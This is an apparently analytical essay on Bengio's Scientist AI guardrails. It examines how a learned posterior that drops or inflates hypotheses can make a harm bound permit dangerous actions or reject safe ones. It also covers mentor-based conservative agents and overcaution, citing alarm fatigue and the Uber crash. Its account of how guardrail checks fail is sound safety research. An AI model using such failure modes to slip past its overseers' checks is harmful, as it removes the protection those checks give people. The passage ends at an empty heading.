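A network that learns q can train on hypotheses it samples from itself. For each one, the training procedure computes prior times likelihood and corrects the network if q doesn't match. If q gives C a probability of one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 draws never include C, in which case the procedure never measures q's error on C.

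The errors the procedure measures can all be zero even when a hypothesis is missing. Prior times likelihood gives the posterior only up to an unknown constant, so the procedure can check ratios between hypotheses but not their absolute probabilities. The exact posterior gives A and B probabilities of 0.62 and 0.30, a ratio of about 2.07. With C missing, q gives them 0.674 and 0.326, which is the same ratio. Knowing the constant would reveal that A and B account for only 92% of it, but the constant is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, including C.

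The omission also makes error bars computed from training error unreliable. They would be narrow, because the network fits A and B perfectly, but centred on an estimate that is far too low. Everyday predictions may not reveal the omission either, because the relief valve works in mild weather under all three hypotheses. Developers may see no clear sign of the problem until the accident happens.

With enough computing power, training should in principle find C. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue in their 2026 paper that it will become vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be confident on a query where the exact posterior is not. Their proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the exact posterior on nearly all the queries it receives. A system that has dropped C has not yet converged on the queries where C matters, and the result doesn't specify how much training that would take. The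 assumption also allows errors on a few rare queries, which could be the dangerous ones.

### One posterior for proposing and rejecting actions

In Bengio's 2024 design, the same network proposes actions and rejects unsafe ones. It uses one posterior over hypotheses for both tasks, and Bengio points out that if the posterior is missing a mode, neither the proposals nor the rejections take that mode into account.

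A planner that lacks C can't deliberately use the frozen valve to cause an accident, because nothing in its model connects frost with the valve. But it can easily cause one by mistake. It proposes high pressure because A and B both predict a good result. The guardrail approves for the same reason, so it adds no protection against this error.

With separate systems, the planner may account for the frost when the guardrail doesn't. A planner trying to avoid harm would then avoid the action, while one trying to cause harm could choose it because the guardrail will let it through. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That makes such gaps less likely, but a system can be more capable overall and still lack a hypothesis the other has.

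### Exploratory sampling

Bengio's first remedy is to take some of the training hypotheses from a more exploratory generator. This can work because the training procedure can score hypotheses from any source. Once that generator produces C, the mismatch between C's high score and its low probability under q reveals the error, and training can correct it.

Suppose one in ten training hypotheses comes from a generator that produces C once in a thousand draws. C then appears about once in 10,000 draws instead of once in a million. Over 100,000 draws, C would appear about ten times on average, and the chance that it never appears falls from about 90% to less than 0.01%.

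That generator is hard to build. If it sampled from the prior, a 100-bit hypothesis would come up only about once in 2^100 draws. A useful generator has to favor hypotheses that are likely to be good, based on their resemblance to known ones or on data that the known ones explain badly. Neither clue helps find a hypothesis that is unlike anything the system has seen and matters only in situations that haven't occurred yet.

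### Seeding with human theories

Bengio's other remedy starts from published hypotheses. He argues that the prior would favour these because the system could describe a published theory with a reference instead of writing it out. If the literature held 100 million items, a reference would take about 27 bits, however long the theory was. This assumes that the description language includes the literature without counting it toward the length of the description. The designers would have to choose to set it up that way.

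He proposes that the system treat each theory it reads as a candidate rather than believe it, and discard those that conflict with the data. He hopes for an approximate guarantee that the system would predict harm from an action whenever a person could have predicted it using a plausible published theory.

If an engineer has published a paper on how frost affects this type of valve, seeding could ensure that the system considers C during training. It would also give developers a list of hypotheses to look for in q. This would help because many accidents have causes that somebody had already described.

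The guarantee Bengio hopes for also requires the system to translate the paper correctly into its own language for hypotheses and score the result correctly. If C takes a lot of computation to use, the system may underestimate its likelihood and discard it, even though an engineer proposed it. If the system keeps C, the search at run time must still find it again when someone proposes action 1.

A rule in the 2026 design covers part of this problem. When a query involves someone's claim that X, the system must include the truth of X among the explanations it considers. Bengio and colleagues intend this to give the Predictor practice in judging published claims during training. But a query about running the plant tonight might not mention the engineer's paper, and then the rule doesn't require the system to consider frost.

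A larger gap is that most published theories are fragments. One paper may report that a certain seal stiffens in the cold, another that a plant's valve uses that seal, and a third that the plant's heating fails in high winds. None of them alone predicts an accident. A million such fragments can form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10^17 triples, so including every fragment is far from including every combination. An expert might immediately combine the three findings and predict an accident, and Bengio's guarantee would have to cover that prediction too.

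Seeding also can't supply what nobody has written down, such as trade secrets, the unwritten knowledge of the people who run the plant, and the effects of actions no human has thought of. Very capable agents most need checking, but their guardrails will have to check many actions of that last kind, so seeding is likely to help least with these agents.

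## How a spurious hypothesis raises the bound, and when it lowers it

Suppose action 2 in the chemical plant is to hold the pressure at a low level overnight, which nobody has tried. S is the hypothesis that the steel usually cracks when the pressure falls. Hundreds of ordinary shutdowns have refuted it, so its exact posterior is about one in a million. Suppose also that q mistakenly gives S a probability of 0.10 and reduces the probability of each other hypothesis by a tenth.

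| Hypothesis | Exact posterior | q | Harm from action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.558 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.02 |
| S | about 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.05, all four hypotheses are in the plausible set. The bound for action 2 rises from 0.02 to 0.90, so the guardrail rejects the action, although it is safe. The average rises from 0.005 to 0.095, so a guardrail that used the average would still permit the action, but barely.

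### Why one spurious hypothesis is enough

A maximum takes its value from a single hypothesis, however probable the others are. The probability of S therefore affects the bound only by determining whether S is in the set. At a probability of 0.049 the bound is 0.02, at 0.05 it is 0.90, and any further increase makes no difference. The average has no such jump, because it rises by about 0.009 for each percentage point of probability S has under q.

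The problem grows with the number of spurious hypotheses, even if each is wrong about very few actions. Suppose α is 0.001 and the set contains fifty spurious hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.001. Each wrongly predicts certain disaster from 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them blocks a given harmless action is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Together they have 5% of q, and they raise the q-weighted harm, averaged over harmless actions, by only 0.0005.

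Bengio considers this error tolerable because it makes the system too cautious and leaves the correct hypothesis among those it consults. The system is too cautious in the example above, but it is an assumption that the correct hypothesis remains among those consulted. That assumption can fail because probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that q assigns to a spurious hypothesis leaves less for the rest.

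### Displacement

Let Z be the hypothesis that the relief valve has a built-in heater. The maintenance records rule this out, but q gives Z a probability of 0.40. If Z were true, running at high pressure in a frost would be safe, so the probability of harm from action 1 under Z is 0.001. The other hypotheses split the remaining 0.60 in their original proportions.

| Hypothesis | q | Sum down to this row | 0.05 × sum | In the set? | Harm from action 1 |
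|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.020 | yes | 0.001 |
| A | 0.372 | 0.772 | 0.039 | yes | 0.001 |
| B | 0.180 | 0.952 | 0.048 | yes | 0.01 |
| C | 0.048 | 1.000 | 0.050 | no | 0.40 |

C falls 0.002 short of the cutoff. The bound for action 1 drops from 0.40 to 0.01, and the guardrail permits the action. The result is the same as if q had dropped C, although q still gives C more than half its proper probability.

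The tipping point is easy to find. If spurious hypotheses that rank above C have a total share s of q, then C has 0.08 × (1 − s), and it leaves the set when this falls below 0.05:

0.08 × (1 − s) < 0.05, so s > 1 − 0.05/0.08 = 0.375.

A spurious hypothesis would need 37.5% of q to displace C, and giving it that much would be a gross error. A hypothesis closer to the cut-off is much easier to displace. If C's exact posterior were 0.06, a spurious share of 17% would be enough. At 0.051, the share would have to be about 5%, because a spurious hypothesis with less would rank below C.

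Whether a given share displaces C also depends on how it is spread and on the rule that selects the set. The α rule compares C with the summed probability of C and the hypotheses ranked above it, so hypotheses ranked below C don't matter. Suppose 400 spurious hypotheses have a probability of 0.001 each, instead of one having 0.40. C still has 0.048, but the sum down to C is now 0.60, so C needs only 0.03 to stay in the set. The spurious hypotheses all fail the rule, and the bound for action 1 remains 0.40. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 would exclude C in both cases, because it ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed. This is a good reason to prefer the α rule when q may spread probability thinly over many bad hypotheses.

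Proposition 3.3 selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm. Z doesn't affect this choice, because Z's product is tiny and the other products all shrink by the same factor. But a spurious hypothesis that predicts moderate harm can replace C and lower the bound. If it has a posterior of 0.25 and predicts harm from action 1 with probability 0.10, its product is 0.025, while C's is then 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.024. The bound falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and the guardrail permits the action because it rejects only actions whose bound exceeds 0.10.

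A spurious hypothesis can predict little harm from one action and serious harm from another. Suppose q gave the 0.40 to S instead of Z, and S predicted almost no harm from action 1 because the pressure stays high. S would then displace C, lowering the bound for action 1 to 0.01 and raising the bound for action 2 to 0.90. The guardrail would permit the dangerous action and reject the safe one, the opposite of its decisions under the exact posterior.

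### Dilution

An average has no cut-off, so nothing can be displaced from it, but benign spurious hypotheses still pull it down. With Z at 0.40, the average harm of action 1 is

0.60 × 0.036 + 0.40 × 0.001 ≈ 0.022,

compared with 0.036 under the exact posterior. The guardrail's verdict doesn't change here, because both figures are below 0.10. An action with an exact average of 0.15 would come out at about 0.09, though, and the guardrail would permit it.

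If spurious hypotheses have a share s of q and the rest keep their proportions, dilution can't lower the average below 1 − s times its exact value. A developer who knows that s is at most 0.40 can therefore divide the computed average by 0.60 to get a figure at least as high as the exact average. No similar correction works for the bound once displacement has removed C from the set, because C's prediction of 0.40 can't be recovered from the remaining figures.

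Spurious probability also makes a sampled search less reliable. With C at 0.048, a search that draws 30 hypotheses from q misses C with probability 0.952^30, or about 23%, up from 8% under the exact posterior. A 99% chance of finding C takes 94 draws instead of 56. How the spurious probability is spread doesn't matter here, because the chance of missing C in a given number of draws depends only on C's probability under q.

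The search that draws hypotheses in proportion to q(H) × h(H) mostly avoids this problem. Z predicts so little harm that it gets only about 2% of the draws for action 1, and C still gets about 88%. But the system must then decide whether the hypothesis it found is plausible enough to count. If it applies the 0.05 cut-off, it will find C and discard it.

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues can average over samples too. Its generator, the Explainer, proposes small sets of statements such as "the valve sticks in frost". The Predictor gives an answer given each set, and the system averages these answers. A far-fetched proposal does little direct damage if the Predictor rates it correctly, but it still takes up a place in a small set. If irrelevant proposals fill the set, the statement about frost may be left out.

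### When the error can only raise the bound

Adding a hypothesis to a set can't lower the set's maximum. If the set computed from q still contains every hypothesis in the exact plausible set, and the system uses the whole set instead of a sample, a spurious hypothesis can raise the bound but can't lower it. For a single action, a weaker condition is enough to keep the bound from falling below the exact one. The set only has to contain one hypothesis, possibly the spurious one, that predicts at least as much harm as the exact bound.

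Under the α rule, the stronger condition holds whenever the spurious hypotheses all rank below the plausible ones and q keeps the plausible ones in proportion. It also holds if the total spurious share is small enough, which for C means at most 37.5%.

Failing that, the developer can lower α. If the spurious share is at most s and the other hypotheses keep their proportions, q gives the true hypothesis at least 1 − s times its exact posterior. Multiplying α by 1 − s therefore restores the guarantee of Proposition 4.5. With s = 0.40, α falls from 0.05 to 0.03, so C, at 0.048, is back in the set. The lower cut-off also lets in more spurious hypotheses, which makes the bound more cautious.

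All of this assumes that the probabilities of the plausible hypotheses shrink evenly. A network that confuses two similar hypotheses may take most of Z's probability from C, because both are about the valve in cold weather. Z would then need far less than 37.5%, and 3.2% would be enough if all of it came from C.

### Checking sampled hypotheses against the data

The developer needs to estimate s, and Bengio describes a way to do it. The network can generate hypotheses from q, and the training procedure can check whether each one is consistent with the data. If a hypothesis fails the check, the network immediately gets a training signal against it. This works because a spurious hypothesis by definition has substantial probability under q. If S has probability 0.10, it turns up about once in ten draws, and the chance of missing it in 100 draws is below 0.003%.

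The check can measure only ratios, so it has to compare S with another hypothesis. Under q, S is about 0.18 times as probable as A. Prior times likelihood gives a ratio of about 0.0000016, so q overstates S relative to A by a factor of roughly 100,000. Further training can correct this, or the developer can remove S and rescale the remaining probabilities.

The same draws can be used to estimate s, the total spurious share. If about 400 of 1,000 sampled hypotheses fail the check, s is probably between 0.37 and 0.43. Removing Z and rescaling raises C from 0.048 back to 0.08 and returns the bound for action 1 to 0.40. Displacement is easier to fix than omission because it usually requires a large spurious share, which is easy to find by sampling.

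The check has to cover reassuring hypotheses, especially the most probable ones, as well as those that cause a rejection. Checking only the latter would save computing power and correct overcaution. When S blocks action 2, the system would test S, discard it and recompute the bound, which would fall to 0.02. But this wouldn't protect against displacement. Z never blocks anything, so the system would never test it.

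The check can miss a spurious hypothesis if it uses only part of the data, because the evidence against the hypothesis may be in the rest. It can also miss one if it compares only likelihoods. K, the copy of A with an added clause that action 2 causes disaster, fits the data exactly as well as A does. If q wrongly gave K a probability of 0.10, the check could detect the error only from K's prior, which is lower than A's because the clause takes 20 extra bits to write down. And if the system underestimates the likelihood of a complicated but correct hypothesis, the check will drop it as spurious.

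### Overcaution that remains with an exact posterior

Some overcaution would remain even if q had no errors. A simple hypothesis that fits all the data but wrongly predicts harm has a real share of the exact posterior, so it passes every check and belongs in the set. The 2025 conference paper by Bengio and colleagues lists how to limit this overcaution as its first open problem. The problem matters in practice because a small α made the guardrail in their bandit experiment reject almost everything.

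Part of the excess disappears if the guardrail counts only the harm that an action adds. The 2026 design already compares the harm expected from releasing an answer with the harm expected from withholding it. A harm bound could make the same comparison within each hypothesis. If a hypothesis predicts that the plant will explode tonight whatever anyone does, it predicts no added harm from action 2 and gives no reason to reject that action. Counting only added harm doesn't help with K, which predicts disaster only if someone takes the action.

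The idea of using a mentor against hypotheses like K comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent tries to earn reward in an unknown environment. It ranks its models of that environment by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of the posterior. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

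An agent like this avoids anything new, so it can also hand a decision to the mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random positive amount, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's best worst-case figure is zero.

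### What the mentor makes possible

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any given kind of event. Let E be an event that has never happened, and let T be the true model. They construct a variant of T that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Before E happens, the variant fits as well as T does, so it can't be ruled out from the data. If β is high enough to keep the variant in the set, any plan that causes E right away has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or lets the mentor act.

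This variant is the same kind of hypothesis as K. The contrived hypotheses that make a harm bound overcautious are what make this agent safe, and the designers don't even have to describe the event they fear. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × P(T)),

where c is the prior of the variant divided by the prior of T. If the variant takes 20 extra bits and P(T) is 0.25, a 95% guarantee requires the set to leave out no more than about 0.00000001 of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period of mentor-led actions could raise the effective value of P(T). It wouldn't raise c, since the two models fit that period equally well if the mentor never causes E.

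The mentor can also refute such hypotheses by acting. If the mentor takes action 2 and no disaster follows, K is ruled out, because it gave that outcome a probability of zero. S, starting at a probability of 0.10, would drop to about 0.01 after a single safe demonstration, well below the cut-off of 0.05. A hypothesis with the same starting probability that predicted harm with probability 0.20 would need four demonstrations to fall below the cut-off. In this design the models of the environment learn only from what happens after an action, so the mentor's willingness to take it doesn't count as evidence that it is safe.

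Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's long-run performance at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help tends to zero. The agent can even outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with a reward of 1/2. The agent eventually chooses the better option more than half the time. An extremely pessimistic agent can therefore still be useful, at least in theory.

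The theory assumes a lot:

- The true environment and the mentor's actual policy both have positive prior probability.
- The agent can compute exact posteriors, which Cohen and Hutter consider tractable only for very simple classes of models.
- Rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so that a worst case of zero is never actually observed.
- An algorithm within set limits on time and memory can recognise the event E.

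The performance results also hold only in the limit, with no figure for how often the agent will need the mentor along the way. The theorems assume exact posteriors, so they don't cover spurious hypotheses either. With β = 0.95, the exact set in the plant example is A, B and C. If q gives Z a probability of 0.40, Z, A and B cover 0.952, so C is left out. If 400 small hypotheses share the 0.40 instead, the set includes C and about 350 of them.

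Using a mentor with a guardrail also requires trusting the mentor not to cause a catastrophe, because the safety theorem excludes events that the mentor causes. If K is true, the mentor causes the disaster by demonstrating action 2. The method transfers the risk of a first attempt to the mentor, which is an improvement only if the mentor knows something the system doesn't or can try the action on a smaller scale. The demonstration must also produce a visible result. Bengio and colleagues allow for settings in which the data never record whether harm occurred, and a safe demonstration would not directly refute K in those settings. Such a demonstration also would not refute a hypothesis that the damage appears ten years later.

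*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the mentor with a default action that is assumed to be safe in every situation. The agent scores each action by its usefulness minus λ times a penalty based on signals from overseers, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. Let B be the most that any action can gain in usefulness over the default, and let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Setting λ to B/κ is enough for safety, so if κ doubles, half the λ is enough. The result requires κ to be above zero. If the overseers give even one harmful action no penalty, raising λ doesn't help, just as extra caution about the hypotheses in a plausible set can't make up for a missing one.

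## Deciding which error to prefer

A developer can usually reduce one of the two errors by accepting more of the other. Lowering the cut-off keeps more plausible hypotheses but also more spurious ones, and raising it does the opposite. The choice of cut-off depends on how serious the consequences of each error are.

### The cost comparison for one hypothesis

Suppose a developer can't tell whether a hypothesis belongs in the plausible set, perhaps because the system could only roughly estimate its likelihood. The hypothesis predicts serious harm from an action that looks safe under every other hypothesis in the set. The developer must reject the action if they keep the hypothesis, but can permit it if they drop the hypothesis.

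Let r be the probability that the exact posterior would put the hypothesis in the set. Keeping it leads to a needless rejection with probability 1 − r, at a cost of R. Dropping it leads to a wrongful permission with probability r, at a cost of L. Keeping it is cheaper on average when

r × L > (1 − r) × R, which means r > R / (L + R).

If a wrongful permission is 1,000 times as bad as a needless rejection, a hypothesis is worth keeping when its probability of being true is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Even a hypothesis that is 99% likely to be spurious is well worth keeping, because dropping it has an expected loss of 10R, where R is the loss from a needless rejection, while keeping it has an expected loss of about R.

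For L to be 1,000 times R, an accident has to cost more than 1,000 times as much as a needless rejection. L is the cost of permitting an action that the exact bound would reject, which is less than the cost of an accident because a plausible hypothesis can still be false. In the chemical plant, C has a posterior of 0.08 and predicts harm from action 1 with probability 0.40, so it adds 0.032 to the chance of an accident. The accident would therefore have to cost about 31,000 times as much as a needless rejection. An explosion might well cost that much more than a night's lost production, but a spoiled batch would not.

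R depends on what else the agent could do. Bengio compares the search for harmful hypotheses to the way a worst-case scenario comes to mind before we act. We hesitate, and sometimes look for a safer path even if it delays or reduces the reward. If the plant can make 95% of its usual output at medium pressure, it loses only 5% of that output by rejecting high pressure.

Rejecting an action can be dangerous. In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option, but they note that the threshold needs a separate analysis wherever abstaining carries risk, and that an agent needs a conservative default action. If the proposed action is to vent gas before the pressure builds up, a needless rejection could be as bad as a wrongful permission. When the two errors are equally bad, the break-even point is 50%, and the developer should keep the hypothesis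 only if it is more likely than not to be plausible.

### A thousand doubtful hypotheses

Now suppose 1,000 doubtful hypotheses each have a 0.2% chance of being plausible, and all of them pass the test above. Suppose also that each one independently rejects any given action with probability 0.5%. A safe action gets past all of them with probability 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, so the guardrail rejects over 99% of safe actions even though each decision to keep a hypothesis was correct by the test.

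If the loss from each kind of error is constant, the needless rejections still lose less than the harm they prevent would. The guardrail can reject a safe action only once, however many hypotheses flag it, so the loss from needless rejections is at most R per action. About two of the 1,000 hypotheses are plausible, and together they flag about 1% of actions. Dropping all 1,000 would permit those actions, with an average loss of 0.01 × 1,000R = 10R per action. Keeping all of them, which in effect switches the agent off, reduces the loss to about a tenth of that.

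Sometimes the right recommendation is not to run the agent. But if it is going to run anyway, we can't assume that an error does the same damage each time it occurs. The hundredth needless rejection in a row does more damage than the first, because by then users are looking for a way around the guardrail. The test for a single hypothesis doesn't account for this because it treats each rejection as an isolated event.

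A developer can deal with this by limiting needless rejections across the whole set. A 5% limit allows ten hypotheses like these, since 1 − 0.995^10 is about 4.9%. Those ten should be the ones that prevent the most expected harm per safe action blocked, counting only harm that no other hypothesis in the set would prevent.

The number of safe actions rejected depends heavily on how independent the hypotheses are. If the 1,000 hypotheses fall into 20 families and the members of each family flag the same actions, the guardrail rejects about 9.5% of safe actions instead of 99%. Most false rejections therefore come from keeping hypotheses that each flag different actions, and keeping near-duplicates adds almost none.

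### The case for keeping doubtful hypotheses

Bengio prefers spurious hypotheses to dropped ones because a confident mistake about harm is severe, and because sampling can expose a spurious hypothesis but not a dropped one. Researchers in simulation-based inference reached a similar preference for their own reasons. They have a program that simulates data for any parameter values, but they can't calculate how probable those values make the real data, so they often train neural networks to approximate the posterior over the parameters.

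Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that posterior approximations should err on the side of being too wide. Physicists often use a posterior to rule values out, for example when they constrain the parameters of a cosmological model. Excluding a plausible value can send research in the wrong direction, while failing to exclude an implausible one does much less damage.

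They illustrate the point with two approximations of the same posterior, one too narrow and one too wide. They measure how close each is to the true posterior by training a classifier to distinguish samples from the two distributions. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart, and 1 means the distributions don't overlap. Both approximations score 0.7, so they are equally good by this measure, but only the narrow one wrongly excludes plausible values.

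Hermans and colleagues propose a one-sided standard. A method is conservative if, over many simulated cases, the smallest region holding, say, 95% of its approximate posterior contains the true value at least 95% of the time. They also point out that this standard is not enough on its own, because a method that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass. Similarly, a guardrail that rejects every action never permits harm but is useless.

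The argument only partly applies to harm bounds. A region that is 10% too wide is slightly less informative, and the next experiment may narrow it. But one extra hypothesis in a plausible set can raise the bound from 0.02 to 0.90, as S did for action 2. Extra parameter values also tend to lie close to plausible ones and make similar predictions, while a spurious hypothesis about the world can predict almost anything. Hermans and colleagues assert, without measuring it, that implausible candidates do little damage. That claim is therefore weaker when the system takes a maximum.

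On the other hand, a scientist who wrongly excludes a value can correct the mistake later, but an explosion permitted by a guardrail can't be undone. Both errors can do more harm in a guardrail than in physics, so the physicist's preference isn't enough to decide which error is better for a guardrail. That preference also helps only while spurious hypotheses don't displace plausible ones.

### What overcaution costs

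The direct loss is the value of the safe actions that the guardrail blocks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether the Predictor might answer "I don't know" all the time. Bengio replied that where the data are thin or training was too short, the system would give a probability far from 0 and 1, and that he prefers this to false confidence when safety is at stake. He added that the guardrail would probably reject a request when the system was this uncertain about harm.

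Rejections would therefore be most common where evidence is scarcest. That includes much new research, which Scientist AI is supposed to help with. Bengio did not estimate how many useful requests it would refuse.

Overcaution can also reduce safety. Suppose a strict guardrail stops 99% of dangerous actions and a milder one stops 90%. If operators always leave the milder one on but switch the strict one off more than about 9% of the time, the strict one prevents less harm.

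Intensive care units have long had this problem. Their monitors sound an alarm when a patient's readings cross a limit, and most alarms need no response. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives estimates of the share that need none, ranging from 72% to 99% in earlier observational studies and up to 94% in more recent reviews. A guardrail could easily end up in the same range. If one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the guardrail rejects every dangerous action and 1% of safe ones, about 91% of its rejections are needless.

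Frequent false alarms reduce nurses' trust in monitors, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review of seven studies covering 389 nurses. In one study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* also reports that staff underestimate the alarms that matter.

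Much of this evidence comes from nurses' own accounts, but *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classified nurses' responses to individual alarms. A response was ineffective if the nurse responded late, or silenced, ignored or deactivated the alarm without investigating. Guidance reduced the share of ineffective responses slightly, from 61% to 53%.

Unlike a monitor, a guardrail blocks an action without waiting for anyone to respond. An operator who no longer trusts it can't ignore a rejection. They have to override it, raise the threshold or remove the guardrail. The last two options affect every later action, so the result could be worse than a nurse's failure to answer one alarm.

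Engineers may also weaken a safeguard in advance because they expect false alarms. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never predicted that path correctly, so in effect it had dropped the correct hypothesis about where she was going.

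The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system would verify the hazard or the human operator would take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the delay took effect in this crash.

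Even after the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if braking could avoid the collision altogether. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would slow it by about 20 mph in one second. Uber's system also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available again and let its own system brake as hard as its limits permitted, even when braking could only reduce the impact.

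The concern about false alarms was one of several causes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to counter their complacency. The engineers' worry was legitimate, since sudden hard braking can cause accidents. But during the one-second delay the car depended on the operator, and Uber had not made sure that she would be watching.

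Neither case involved a harm bound, so they don't show how many needless rejections the users of an AI guardrail would tolerate. But they are a reason not to assume that a cautious guardrail will stay in place as designed. Competition adds to the pressure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies fear dropping out of the race if they put safety first, though he expects most to adopt a method that offers both safety and capability. Wiblin added that this depends on how much companies must give up to use the method, and every needless rejection increases that amount.

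Wiblin also described why many researchers prefer to patch existing systems. If simple fixes cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they remove four times as much risk as a better method that eliminates the last 10%. Bengio replied that removing the last 10% is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, and that the two approaches are compatible. But a guardrail can guarantee zero risk from the agent only by rejecting everything the agent proposes, so the logarithmic argument, taken literally, would justify any number of spurious hypotheses and can't help a developer decide how many to accept.

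### Accurate inference with a cautious decision rule

Both preferences so far bias the set of hypotheses. The alternative is to make the posterior as accurate as possible and put all the caution into the rule that uses it.

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on what happens if the hypothesis is wrong. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

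Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Whoever has to act can then combine these probabilities with how much harm each error would do. A scientist can't know every use others will make of a hypothesis, and the harm from an error depends on the use. For example, the evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough for giving it to animals but not to children.

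Jeffrey's objection applies to a plausible set. C, the hypothesis that the relief valve sticks in hard frost, matters both for deciding whether to run the plant at high pressure and for deciding whether to add a valve inspection to tomorrow's schedule. A single cut-off can't suit both decisions. If the system reports that C has a probability of 0.08, the people making each decision can weigh that figure against the consequences of their own options.

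Suppose an action brings a benefit b and an accident would cause a loss H. Permitting the action has positive expected value when the average probability of harm is below b/H. With an exact posterior, maximizing expected value doesn't require a worst case, because the average already weights every hypothesis by its probability, whereas the maximum discards that information.

Averaging can also be stricter than taking the maximum. The threshold of 0.10 in the running example treats an accident as ten times as bad as the action is good. If an accident is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.001. The average harm is 0.036 for action 1 and 0.005 for action 2, so the guardrail rejects both, whereas the harm bound with a threshold of 0.10 would permit action 2.

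The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues follows this division of labour. They train the Predictor to match the posterior and put the caution in the guardrail threshold, which they set to allow for estimation error. If the threshold is 0.10 and the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, the designer can set the guardrail to accept only estimates below 0.08. They treat the acceptable level of remaining risk as a value judgement for the designer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said society should set that level according to the kind of harm.

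Keeping the caution in one place makes it visible. Suppose one team inflates the harm estimates fivefold to be safe, another multiplies them by five again to allow for error, and a third divides the 0.10 threshold by five. The guardrail then rejects any action with a true harm probability above 0.10/125 = 0.0008. In the chemical plant, that rules out an action with a harm probability of 0.001, though nobody chose such a strict limit.

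### Why an approximation complicates this division

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists need only assign probabilities. He argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. That may be right for an ideal reasoner, but a computed posterior depends on someone's decisions about when to stop training, how many hypotheses to draw and how precisely to estimate each likelihood. A decision-maker who receives q can't undo those decisions, or discover that C is missing by changing the threshold.

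So Jeffrey is right about how the probabilities should be used, and Rudner is right that the consequences of error have to influence how much work goes into producing them. For an average, we can calculate how much accuracy is enough. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any group of hypotheses. Since harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the average under q can't differ from the average under p by more than ε. If a guardrail using q subtracts ε from its threshold, it will therefore reject every action that an exact average would reject at the original threshold.

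When q drops C, ε is 0.08 and the average for action 1 falls to 0.004. The exact average can then be at most 0.084, below the threshold of 0.10, so the guardrail can safely permit the action if it judges by the average. (The exact average is 0.036.) But if an accident is 1,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, the threshold is 0.001 and ε has to be smaller than that. If it is a million times as bad, ε has to be below one in a million. The higher the stakes, the more accurate the posterior has to be. Otherwise ε alone reaches the threshold and the guardrail rejects every action.

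A similar allowance doesn't work for the harm bound. Dropping C lowers the bound for action 1 by 0.39, nearly four times the threshold, and no margin smaller than the threshold could correct an error of that size. If the guardrail uses the maximum, the system has to protect against dropped hypotheses earlier, when it decides which hypotheses to keep.

Even the 2026 design is not entirely neutral between the errors. Bengio and colleagues require epistemic caution, which a Predictor violates by giving a probability within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 when the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that extreme. With ρ = 0.03, an estimate of 0.004 for action 1 is a violation, because the exact posterior is 0.036. Unnecessary doubt is never a violation, so a Predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would pass. Bengio and colleagues exclude that Predictor by also requiring convergence to the posterior.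 But training takes place under limited computing power, and under that limit the one-sided requirement favors unnecessary doubt over overconfidence.

### Where the caution should go

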